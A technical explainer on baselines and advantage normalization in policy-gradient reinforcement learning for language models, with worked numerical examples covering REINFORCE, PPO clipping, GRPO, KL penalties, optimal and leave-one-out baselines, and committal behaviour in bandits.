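# Baselines and advantage normalization in policy-gradient reinforcement learning

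## How policy-gradient training works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a reward (a number that rates the outcome), and changes its parameters so that better-rated behaviour becomes more frequent. Policy-gradient methods do this directly, by raising or lowering the probability of the actions the system has just tried. Researchers used them on simulated robots and video games before applying them to language models, where they now improve performance in mathematics and programming. Most implementations subtract a reference level, called the baseline, from the reward before using it in the update, and many then divide the result by a standard deviation or by the length of the response. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but the divisions generally change it and can alter what the model learns.

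Most of the vocabulary comes from three publications. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gave the basic update and named it REINFORCE. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several update steps from one batch of samples without badly degrading the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several responses to the same question, so it needs no second network to predict rewards.

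### From expected reward to REINFORCE

A policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over actions, where $\theta$ are its adjustable parameters. The return is the sum of the rewards for its actions over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Training aims to maximize the expected return, the average return over everything the policy might do.

For a language model, the prompt is a question $q$, and the model writes a response $o$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response. A single reward $R$ for the whole response usually arrives at the end. Responses always end, so there is no need to discount, and the return equals the reward. If a checker scores the response as right or wrong, $R$ is 1 or 0, and the expected reward on a question is the success rate $p$, the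 probability that the current policy answers it correctly.

For one question, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(q,o),$$

and training averages this over questions. To climb it, one needs its gradient with respect to $\theta$. The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_o R(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q).$$

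This sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. Nor is it an average under the policy, so, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, point out, drawing samples from the policy does not estimate it directly. The log-derivative identity removes the difficulty. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, hence $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting gives

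$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(q,o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big].$$

The gradient is now an average over the policy's own responses. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, called the score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. The REINFORCE estimator is the reward times the score for one sampled response.

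The estimator needs no derivative of the reward, so the checker can be any program. The score is also easy to compute with backpropagation, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which makes the score a sum of $|o|$ token-level scores. Williams's acronym REINFORCE already included a baseline. It stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", where the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline and the characteristic eligibility is the score. Williams proved that if the baseline does not depend on the sampled action, the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and points exactly along it when all parameters share one learning rate.

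For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and can only answer a question rightly or wrongly, with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of answering rightly. The score is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one, and the true gradient of the success rate is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.2$, the true gradient is 0.16. REINFORCE gives an estimate of 0.8 when the sampled answer is right, which happens one time in five, and 0 otherwise. These estimates average to the true gradient, but each one is either five times the true gradient or zero. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.32, twice the true gradient, and averaging 16 independent samples reduces it to 0.08. Much of the work on policy-gradient methods has tried to reduce this noise with less computation than drawing more samples would take.

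### State, value and advantage

The state is whatever the policy conditions on when it picks the next action, which here is the question plus the tokens written so far. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under the current policy. With a right-or-wrong checker, $V(s)$ is the probability that the policy, continuing from $s$, will finish with a correct answer. Before the first token, this probability equals $p$.

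The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state before it. If a half-written solution has a 30% chance of ending correctly and the next token raises that to 50%, the token has an advantage of $+0.2$, whatever the final outcome. Over a whole response, the observed advantage is $R - p$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the policy's probability of answering correctly. At $p = 0.2$, a correct answer has an advantage of $+0.8$ and a wrong one $-0.2$; at $p = 0.9$, the advantages are $+0.1$ and $-0.9$.

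The true value function of a large model is unknown, so practitioners use an estimate. Let $b$ be any baseline and $\hat A = R - b$ the resulting advantage. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the value at each token. It then combines the observed outcome with the critic's predictions for later tokens. Relying more on those predictions usually reduces noise, but it also introduces the critic's errors into the gradient.

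*DeepSeekMath* notes that a language model's critic is typically about as large as the policy, which adds substantial memory and compute. Accurate values for earlier tokens are also hard to learn because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO drops the critic and computes the baseline from the rewards of all the responses in a group sampled for the same prompt, including the response being scored. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage, so GRPO does not distinguish steps that affected the reward from steps that didn't.

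Critics are still useful, though. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared methods with and without a critic in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when batches were small. On short mathematics problems, at about 1,000 responses per update, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic and drew level with the versions that relied on it less. On a simulated running robot with 200-step episodes, two of the three PPO versions were still ahead at the largest batch tested, 65,536 episodes.

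### One training step with a right-or-wrong checker

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no preliminary fine-tuning on worked examples. This run made GRPO popular, and each step went as follows.

1. Draw a batch of questions with known answers, here 32.
2. Sample a group of $G$ responses to each question from the policy. With $G = 16$ this gives 512 responses, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later in the run.
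3. Compute the rewards. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer, which the model must put in a prescribed format, with the known one; for programming problems, it runs test cases. DeepSeek-AI added a format reward for keeping the reasoning inside designated tags.
4. Turn the rewards into advantages.
5. Multiply the score of each token by the advantage of its response, average, and move the parameters in the resulting direction.

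Many later experiments simplify the third step. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, for instance, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) score a response 1 if it contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

If only the first response in a group of $G = 4$ is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. With the group mean as baseline, $b = 0.25$ and the advantages are $+0.75$, $-0.25$, $-0.25$ and $-0.25$. GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the first response, including any false start the model recovered from, and pushes down the probability of every token in the other three, including sound steps before the error. These misdirected updates cancel only over many groups, because useful steps appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones.

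R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such steps.

### The PPO clipped objective

The derivation of REINFORCE assumes on-policy samples, that is, responses drawn from the very policy that is about to change. Large training runs bend this rule because generating text is slow. DeepSeek-AI sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512. By the last batch, the policy had already moved 15 times since it wrote the responses. PPO deals with this through the ratio $\rho_t$ between the probability of a token under the current policy and its probability under the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated it:

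$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}.$$

Training makes good tokens more likely and bad tokens less likely, but it stops pushing on a token once its probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction.

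With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. The limit applies in only one direction for each sign of the advantage, so if a token with a negative advantage has risen to 0.15, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still lowers its probability.

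At the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1 and the gradient of $\rho_t$ is the token's score. PPO and REINFORCE then give the same update if they use the same advantages and average over tokens in the same way, so an analysis of baselines and normalization can usually ignore clipping and consider only the number that multiplies the score.

Clipping greatly improved results in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues tested several objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was $-0.39$, worse than random, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping is looser in language-model training. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI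 set $\varepsilon$ to 10. This allows probability ratios from $-9$ to 11, but the lower limit has no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from one round of sampling to the next. It does not limit the total distance over a long run, and many implementations therefore add a penalty for straying from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

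$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(q,o)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid q)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. So the formula rewards good responses and charges the policy for making them much more probable than the reference model did, at a price $\beta$. A response that has become 100 times as probable costs about $4.6\beta$. That is 0.18 at the value of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and less than 0.005 at the 0.001 that DeepSeek-AI chose for R1-Zero. (Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in 2017, but theirs measured the distance from the previous policy and was an alternative to clipping.)

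*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early use of the penalty in language-model training, with a reward that came from a network trained on human judgements. Such a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may learn to exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A rule-based checker largely removes that concern, so Liu and colleagues set $\beta = 0$, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need. DeepSeek-AI kept a small penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

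Implementations also differ in where they put the penalty. It can go into the reward, because Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the gradient of $J_\beta$ has the REINFORCE form with $R$ replaced by $R - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. PPO for language models usually includes the penalty in the reward, so any subtraction or division used to compute advantages also applies to the penalty. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term, so its advantages depend only on the rewards.

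### Two meanings of "bias"

The literature on normalization uses the word "bias" for two different things, and several disputes are hard to follow without separating them.

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Let $g$ be the true gradient of expected reward, and $\hat g_B$ an estimate averaged over $B$ independent samples. Wei and colleagues write its mean squared error as

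$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_B] - g\|^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $V$ is the variance of a single-sample estimate. The first term on the right is the squared statistical bias. More samples shrink the second term and leave the first where it was. Plain REINFORCE has no statistical bias, however noisy it is, whereas an estimate that leans on an imperfect critic generally has some. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) uses the word in this sense too, but for the advantage instead of the gradient: its subject is the average error of the advantage estimate once training leaves out groups whose responses all receive the same reward.

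The other meaning of "bias" is a systematic preference in what the model learns. In GRPO, dividing by $|o|$ reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so training comes to favour long wrong answers over short wrong ones. Liu and colleagues call this a "length bias". They use "difficulty bias" for the extra weight that dividing by a group's standard deviation gives to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

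The two often occur together, since a rule that reweights responses or questions no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. But whether an estimate is statistically biased depends on what it is supposed to estimate. Suppose two questions have success rates of 0.5 and 0.1, each governed by its own parameter as in the one-parameter policy above. The gradient of the average success rate is 0.125 for the first parameter and 0.045 for the second. A rule that doubles the harder question's contribution gives 0.125 and 0.09 on average. This is a biased estimate of the original gradient at any batch size, but an unbiased estimate of the gradient of an objective that counts the harder question twice. That objective is the rule's implied objective, and whether it is worse to maximize than the plain success rate is not a statistical question.

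A trained model can develop a preference even when the gradient estimate is unbiased. For example, if longer responses are correct more often, an unbiased estimator will make responses longer. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily throughout training, which DeepSeek-AI took as a sign that the model was learning to solve problems by reasoning at greater length. Liu and colleagues replied that dividing by the response length $|o|$ may have caused part of the growth. The length curve looks much the same under either explanation, so telling them apart requires comparing runs with and without the division.

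## Why subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged

REINFORCE multiplies the score of a sampled response by its reward $R$. With a baseline, it multiplies the score by $R - b$ instead. The two average updates differ by $b$ times the average score, and the average score is zero for every policy. To see why, write the average as a sum over responses and undo the log-derivative identity:

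$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = \sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \nabla_\theta \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = \nabla_\theta J - b \cdot 0 = \nabla_\theta J.$$

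*The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) gives this short proof of Williams's result. For the one-parameter policy from the previous section, the average score is $p(1-p) + (1-p)(-p) = 0$.

Liu and colleagues apply the same argument to each next token, given the question and the text so far. The baseline may therefore change from token to token, provided it does not depend on the token about to be sampled. A critic that serves only as a baseline adds no statistical bias, however poor its predictions. In PPO, the critic introduces bias because its predictions are also used in place of later outcomes.

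Subtracting a baseline is an example of what statisticians call the control variate method. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, one subtracts a second quantity whose average is known and which tends to rise and fall with the first. Here the second quantity is $b$ times the score, which has an average of zero. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) analyses baselines as control variates. The subtraction reduces noise only if the two quantities are correlated strongly enough, so a badly chosen baseline can make the estimate noisier while leaving its average correct.

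### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, so it can be moved outside the average, that the average is over responses sampled from the current policy, and that nothing else multiplies the score. Common training methods depart from each of these assumptions.

The baseline must be independent of the sampled response, given the question. It can be a constant, a prediction made from the question, an average over earlier batches, or the mean reward of other responses to the same question. It cannot use the sampled response's own reward or length.

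Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the responses come from the current policy. Suppose the one-parameter policy generated its responses at $p = 0.5$ and has since moved to $p = 0.6$. The scores are now $0.4$ and $-0.6$, but the two answers still appear equally often in the old data, so the average score is $-0.1$. Subtracting $b$ then changes the average update by $0.1b$. Multiplying each score by the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ makes the average score zero again, because the old probabilities cancel and leave $\sum_o \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ as before. PPO's clipping can make the average nonzero again, since it drops some tokens from the update.

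Finally, the score must not be multiplied by any other factor that varies with the response. With an extra weight $w(o)$, the average becomes $\sum_o w(o)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, which is generally zero only when $w$ is the same for every response. Suppose two responses of 100 and 200 tokens are equally likely and have scores of $0.5$ and $-0.5$. Dividing each score by the response's length makes the average $0.00125$ in the direction of the shorter response. Subtracting a positive baseline therefore pushes the policy towards the longer response, even if both earn the same reward. GRPO applies such weights when it divides by the response's length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on the response's own reward.

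### Two actions with rewards of 11 and 10

A policy chooses between two actions, each with probability 0.5, and receives a reward of 11 for the first and 10 for the second. Increasing its single parameter raises the probability of the first action, and the scores are $0.5$ and $-0.5$. The true gradient is 0.25.

| Baseline | Update if the first action is sampled | Update if the second action is sampled | Mean | Standard deviation |
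|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 20 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Without a baseline, both rewards are large and positive, so each update strongly reinforces the sampled action, which is the worse one half the time. The policy improves on average only because 5.5 is slightly more than 5. With $b = 10.5$, the worse action has a negative advantage, and both possible updates favour the better action by the same amount. A baseline of 20 makes both advantages negative, so each update discourages the sampled action, but the average gradient is still 0.25.

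Without a baseline, matching the precision of a single sample at $b = 10$ would take 441 samples, because the standard deviation is 21 times as large and averaging $n$ samples divides it by only $\sqrt{n}$.

### The minimum-variance baseline

Write $s$ for the score. It has one component per parameter, so the usual measure of noise is the variance summed over all components:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\, \|s\|^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J\|^2.$$

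The last term does not contain $b$. Setting the derivative of the first to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\|s\|^2] = 0$, and therefore

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\, \|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

This is an average reward in which responses with large scores count for more. Such responses move the parameters furthest, so a poorly centred reward does the most damage there. The value function $V$ is the plain average reward, and the two differ by

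$$b^* - V = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, \|s\|^2)}{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]}.$$

The variance-minimizing baseline $b^*$ equals the mean reward when the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score $s$, as *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) points out. Greensmith and colleagues showed that any other baseline $b$ adds variance equal to its squared distance from $b^*$, weighted by the squared score. For a single question, this is $(b - b^*)^2\, \mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]$.

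The gap between the optimal baseline and the value function can matter. For a choice between two actions, Weaver and Tao cite a formula for the optimal baseline that Peter Dayan published in 1990, which weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action. If a checker gives 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, and the policy picks the right one with probability $p$, the formula gives $b^* = 1 - p$, whereas the value function is $p$. At $p = 0.2$, the optimal baseline of 0.8 makes both possible updates equal to the true gradient of 0.16, so there is no noise. Using the value function as the baseline gives updates of 0.64 or 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.24, a modest improvement on the 0.32 of plain REINFORCE.

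At $p = 0.8$, using the value function as the baseline gives a noisier gradient estimate than using no baseline. The standard deviation is again 0.24, compared with 0.08 for plain REINFORCE, because the optimal baseline is 0.2, which is closer to zero than to 0.8. For this policy, subtracting the success rate adds noise whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds.

The example is extreme because the rarer answer always has the larger score, but the same tendency appears in larger problems. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues note that the covariance typically becomes negative during training, as the gradient shrinks on actions with high rewards. The value function then lies above the minimum-variance baseline.

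For tasks that give a reward at every step, Weaver and Tao proved that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In a three-state test problem, it rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4 to very nearly the average reward at 0.99. Greensmith and colleagues showed, however, that the average can be suboptimal. On a simple three-state problem from earlier work, with a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal baseline gave more accurate gradient estimates than the average value did.

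Both results hold because the gap per step shrinks in proportion to $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but the estimate for each action subtracts the baseline from roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ future rewards. The total gap therefore does not necessarily shrink.

Language-model training rarely uses $b^*$. The formula needs the size of each response's score separately, but ordinary backpropagation returns only the gradient summed over a batch. *DORA* (2026), which describes a system for training language models asynchronously, calls the correction to the mean reward generally impractical to compute for text generation. Most methods ignore the correction and estimate the value function. Minimizing variance also does not guarantee good learning. Chung and colleagues found a problem in which the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy stuck on an inferior action.

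### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline $\phi(a)$ that varies with the sampled action $a$ generally changes the average gradient. Subtracting it removes the average of $\phi(a)$ times the score, $\sum_a \phi(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)$, from that gradient. If $\phi(a)$ equals the reward of each action, every advantage is zero and the policy never learns.

The remedy is to calculate the missing part and add it back:

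$$\hat g = \big(R - \phi(a)\big)\, s + \sum_{a'} \phi(a')\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a').$$

In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, setting $\phi$ to those rewards makes the first term zero for either action. The correction term is $0.25 \times 11 - 0.25 \times 10 = 0.25$, which is the exact gradient. An accurate $\phi$ can remove all the noise that comes from the choice of action, while a baseline that ignores the action generally cannot. In 2017 and 2018, several groups trained neural networks to supply $\phi$ for simulated robots and reported large reductions in variance and faster learning.

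Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, traced those gains to other causes. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into parts due to the states the policy visits, the actions it samples there, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the sampled action. On a simulated humanoid with ordinary discounted returns, the variance from later events was much larger, so even a perfect $\phi$ would have helped little. A perfect $\phi$ would have helped when a critic's predictions had already reduced that later variance, but the learned versions of $\phi$ did no better than learned baselines that ignored the action.

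Tucker and colleagues then examined the published code. Q-Prop, one of the methods, divided the first term of the estimator by a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ computed over the batch, but left the correction term as it was. If $g$ is the true gradient and $c$ the correction, and one treats $\hat\sigma$ as fixed, the average update becomes

$$\frac{g - c}{\hat\sigma} + c,$$

which generally points in a different direction from $g$ unless $\hat\sigma = 1$. Dividing both terms restores the direction. On two simulated robots, this corrected version performed about as well as TRPO, a forerunner of PPO with no action-dependent baseline, while the original Q-Prop beat both. Its advantage had come from accepting statistical bias in exchange for lower variance.

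A second method had reportedly reduced variance by up to six orders of magnitude. The comparison used a poorly fitted value function, and adding an ordinary baseline reduced variance by a similar amount. The code also fitted the baseline to the same batch it then used to compute the gradient. The baseline therefore depended indirectly on the sampled actions, and a sufficiently flexible network could memorize the rewards and reduce every advantage to zero. A third method's gain in robot experiments disappeared after Tucker and colleagues corrected two errors in the code.

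Tucker and colleagues gained more by improving an ordinary baseline than by using one that depends on the action. Robot benchmarks stop after a fixed number of steps, but most value functions did not account for the time left. Including the remaining time in the value function gave better results than TRPO and the unbiased action-dependent baseline. These experiments covered robot control, where a single action seldom decides the outcome. Tucker and colleagues expected action-dependent baselines to be more useful in tasks where it does, such as when one step takes an agent over a cliff.

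### The group mean and the leave-one-out baseline

When a group contains $G$ responses to the same question, the other $G - 1$ rewards provide a baseline without a critic:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

This is the leave-one-out baseline, which is used in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). The responses are sampled independently, so $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$, and subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

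GRPO subtracts the mean $\bar R$ of the whole group, which includes $R_i$ itself. This breaks the independence condition, but the consequence is mild. The group's total reward is $R_i + (G-1)\, b_i$, so

$$R_i - \bar R = R_i - \frac{R_i + (G-1)\, b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

With the group mean as the baseline, every advantage is the leave-one-out advantage multiplied by the same constant, $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ samples. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the leave-one-out advantages are $1, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13$, and multiplying by $\tfrac34$ gives the group-mean advantages of $0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25$. The average update therefore points in the same direction as the true gradient but is smaller, at half its size for $G = 2$, three quarters for $G = 4$ and about 94% for $G = 16$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*,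 conclude, as Liu and colleagues did earlier, that adjusting the learning rate can compensate for the difference. Two small effects remain: a KL penalty added to the loss as a separate term becomes relatively stronger by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, and if group sizes vary, questions with smaller groups receive slightly less weight.

In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues rewrite the leave-one-out gradient as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair contributes

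$$\tfrac12\,(s_i - s_j)(R_i - R_j).$$

The formula now contains comparisons between pairs and no baseline. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, so a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update. Zhou and colleagues also used the pairwise form to compare the leave-one-out baseline with the true value function. The main part of the error, proportional to $1/G$, is the same for both, but estimating the baseline from the group adds a term proportional to $1/G^2$.

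For the one-parameter policy at $p = 0.2$, this further term raises the variance by 89% at $G = 2$, 30% at $G = 4$ and 6% at $G = 16$, compared with subtracting the true success rate. A better estimate of the success rate can therefore reduce the variance substantially in small groups but only slightly in large ones.

### Better baselines for language models

With four responses per question, the leave-one-out baseline averages only three rewards. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, improve it by borrowing information from the other questions in the batch. They adapt an idea that the statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James developed in the 1950s and 1960s: when estimating many averages at once, one can reduce the total error by pulling each estimate towards the overall mean. Their shrinkage baseline is

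$$b_i = (1 - \lambda)\, \bar R_{-i} + \lambda\, \bar R_{\text{other}},$$

where $\bar R_{-i}$ is the leave-one-out mean for the question and $\bar R_{\text{other}}$ is the mean reward on all the other questions. In a batch of $n$ questions, the best weight is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{v}{v + u}.$$

Here $v$ is the average sampling variance of a leave-one-out mean, and $u$ is the variance of the true success rates across questions. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.3 and half 0.7, so $u = 0.04$. With four responses per question, $v = 0.21/3 = 0.07$, and in a large batch $\lambda^*$ is about 0.64. The best baseline thus gives more weight to the rest of the batch than to the question's own responses. With 16 responses per question, $v$ falls to 0.014 and $\lambda^*$ to about 0.26.

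For any one question, this baseline is a biased estimate of the success rate, since it shifts the estimate up for hard questions and down for easy ones. The gradient is still unbiased because Zeng and colleagues leave the response being scored out of both means and estimate $\lambda$ from the other questions only.

In training runs with four models, the shrinkage baseline reduced gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% relative to RLOO. The smallest reduction is equivalent to using about 13% more samples, and the largest to using about three times as many. Part of the reduction may come from differences between the policies, which diverge over separate runs. But Zeng and colleagues also compared gradient estimates at saved checkpoints with gradients computed from many more samples, and the shrinkage estimates were closer than RLOO's.

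The effect on accuracy was smaller. The model had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each result is the average of five runs. The table compares the shrinkage baseline with the best of five alternatives at each group size.

| Responses per question | Shrinkage baseline | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.22% | 54.82% |
| 4 | 57.33% | 56.47% |
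| 8 | 58.93% | 58.31% |

The shrinkage baseline came first at all three group sizes, though by less than one percentage point, and the second-place method varied. On logic puzzles, the shrinkage baseline's accuracy was 4.8% to 15.2% higher than RLOO's in relative terms.

A different line of work returns to the minimum-variance formula and looks for a cheap substitute for the score's size. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives the formula for a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, simplify it by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are roughly perpendicular and similar in size. The squared norm of a response's score is then proportional to its length, and $b^*$ becomes a length-weighted average reward:

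$$b = \frac{\sum_i |o_i|\, R_i}{\sum_i |o_i|}.$$

If the one correct response in a group of four has 500 tokens and the wrong ones have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500, this baseline is $500/4000 = 0.125$, half the ordinary group mean.

Like the group mean, it includes the response's own reward, but here the effect is more than a change of step size. If response $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the group's tokens, and $b_{-i}$ is the length-weighted average of the others, then

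$$R_i - b = (1 - w_i)(R_i - b_{-i}).$$

In the example, the factor $1 - w_i$ is 0.875 for the shortest response and 0.625 for the longest. It varies with the sampled response, so the average update is no longer an exact multiple of the true gradient. The bias shrinks as the group grows, and using $b_{-i}$ as the baseline would remove it with almost no extra computation.

Hao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, training both strictly on-policy with eight responses per question. Their method's single-attempt accuracy was 95.26% on the MATH-500 benchmark, against 95.10% for GRPO. It was 68.50% against 67.96% on AIME 2024, and 50.00% against 50.21% on AIME 2025. These differences are too small to show that length weighting helps. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of length weighting, because only GRPO divided its advantages by the group's standard deviation.

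## How the choice of baseline still affects learning

The proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged applies to a single update from a fixed policy. During training, each update changes the policy that samples the next actions, so an unlucky update can make later samples worse. Averages over a single step do not capture this effect. Chung and colleagues studied it mainly in bandits, problems where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and immediately receives a reward.

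### Equal variance, different behaviour

The baselines $b^* + \epsilon$ and $b^* - \epsilon$, where $b^*$ is the minimum-variance baseline, give the same average update and the same variance, but they affect training differently. With the lower baseline, most advantages are positive, so most updates raise the probability of the sampled action, even if it is a bad one. The policy then samples that action more often and reinforces it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With the higher baseline, most advantages are negative, so most updates move probability from the sampled action to the others. This non-committal behaviour can be slow, but it keeps the policy exploring.

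Chung and colleagues' main illustration is a bandit with three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The softmax policy has one parameter $\theta$ per arm and picks each arm with probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$. It starts with a probability of about 0.6% on the best arm and 88% on the worst. They ran 15 trials for each baseline, using natural policy gradient, a variant of the usual update. With a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the 0.7 arm. With a baseline 0.5 above $b^*$, every trial ended at the best arm. Using $b^*$ led some trials to the 0.7 arm. Using the value function as the baseline led none there, but learning was slow.

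### Why natural policy gradient can get stuck

Natural policy gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a softmax bandit, this amounts to changing only the sampled arm's parameter, by

$$\eta\, \frac{R - b}{\pi(a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\pi(a)$ the probability of the sampled arm. The step does not shrink as the policy becomes certain.

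Suppose the earlier one-parameter policy chooses between two arms with rewards 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability $p$. The natural update to $\theta$ is $\eta(1-b)/p$ after the better arm and $\eta b/(1-p)$ after the worse one. The expected update is $\eta$ for every baseline $b$. At $b = -1$, however, each draw of the worse arm lowers $\theta$ by at least $\eta$. Chung and colleagues ran this case 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs got stuck on the worse arm.

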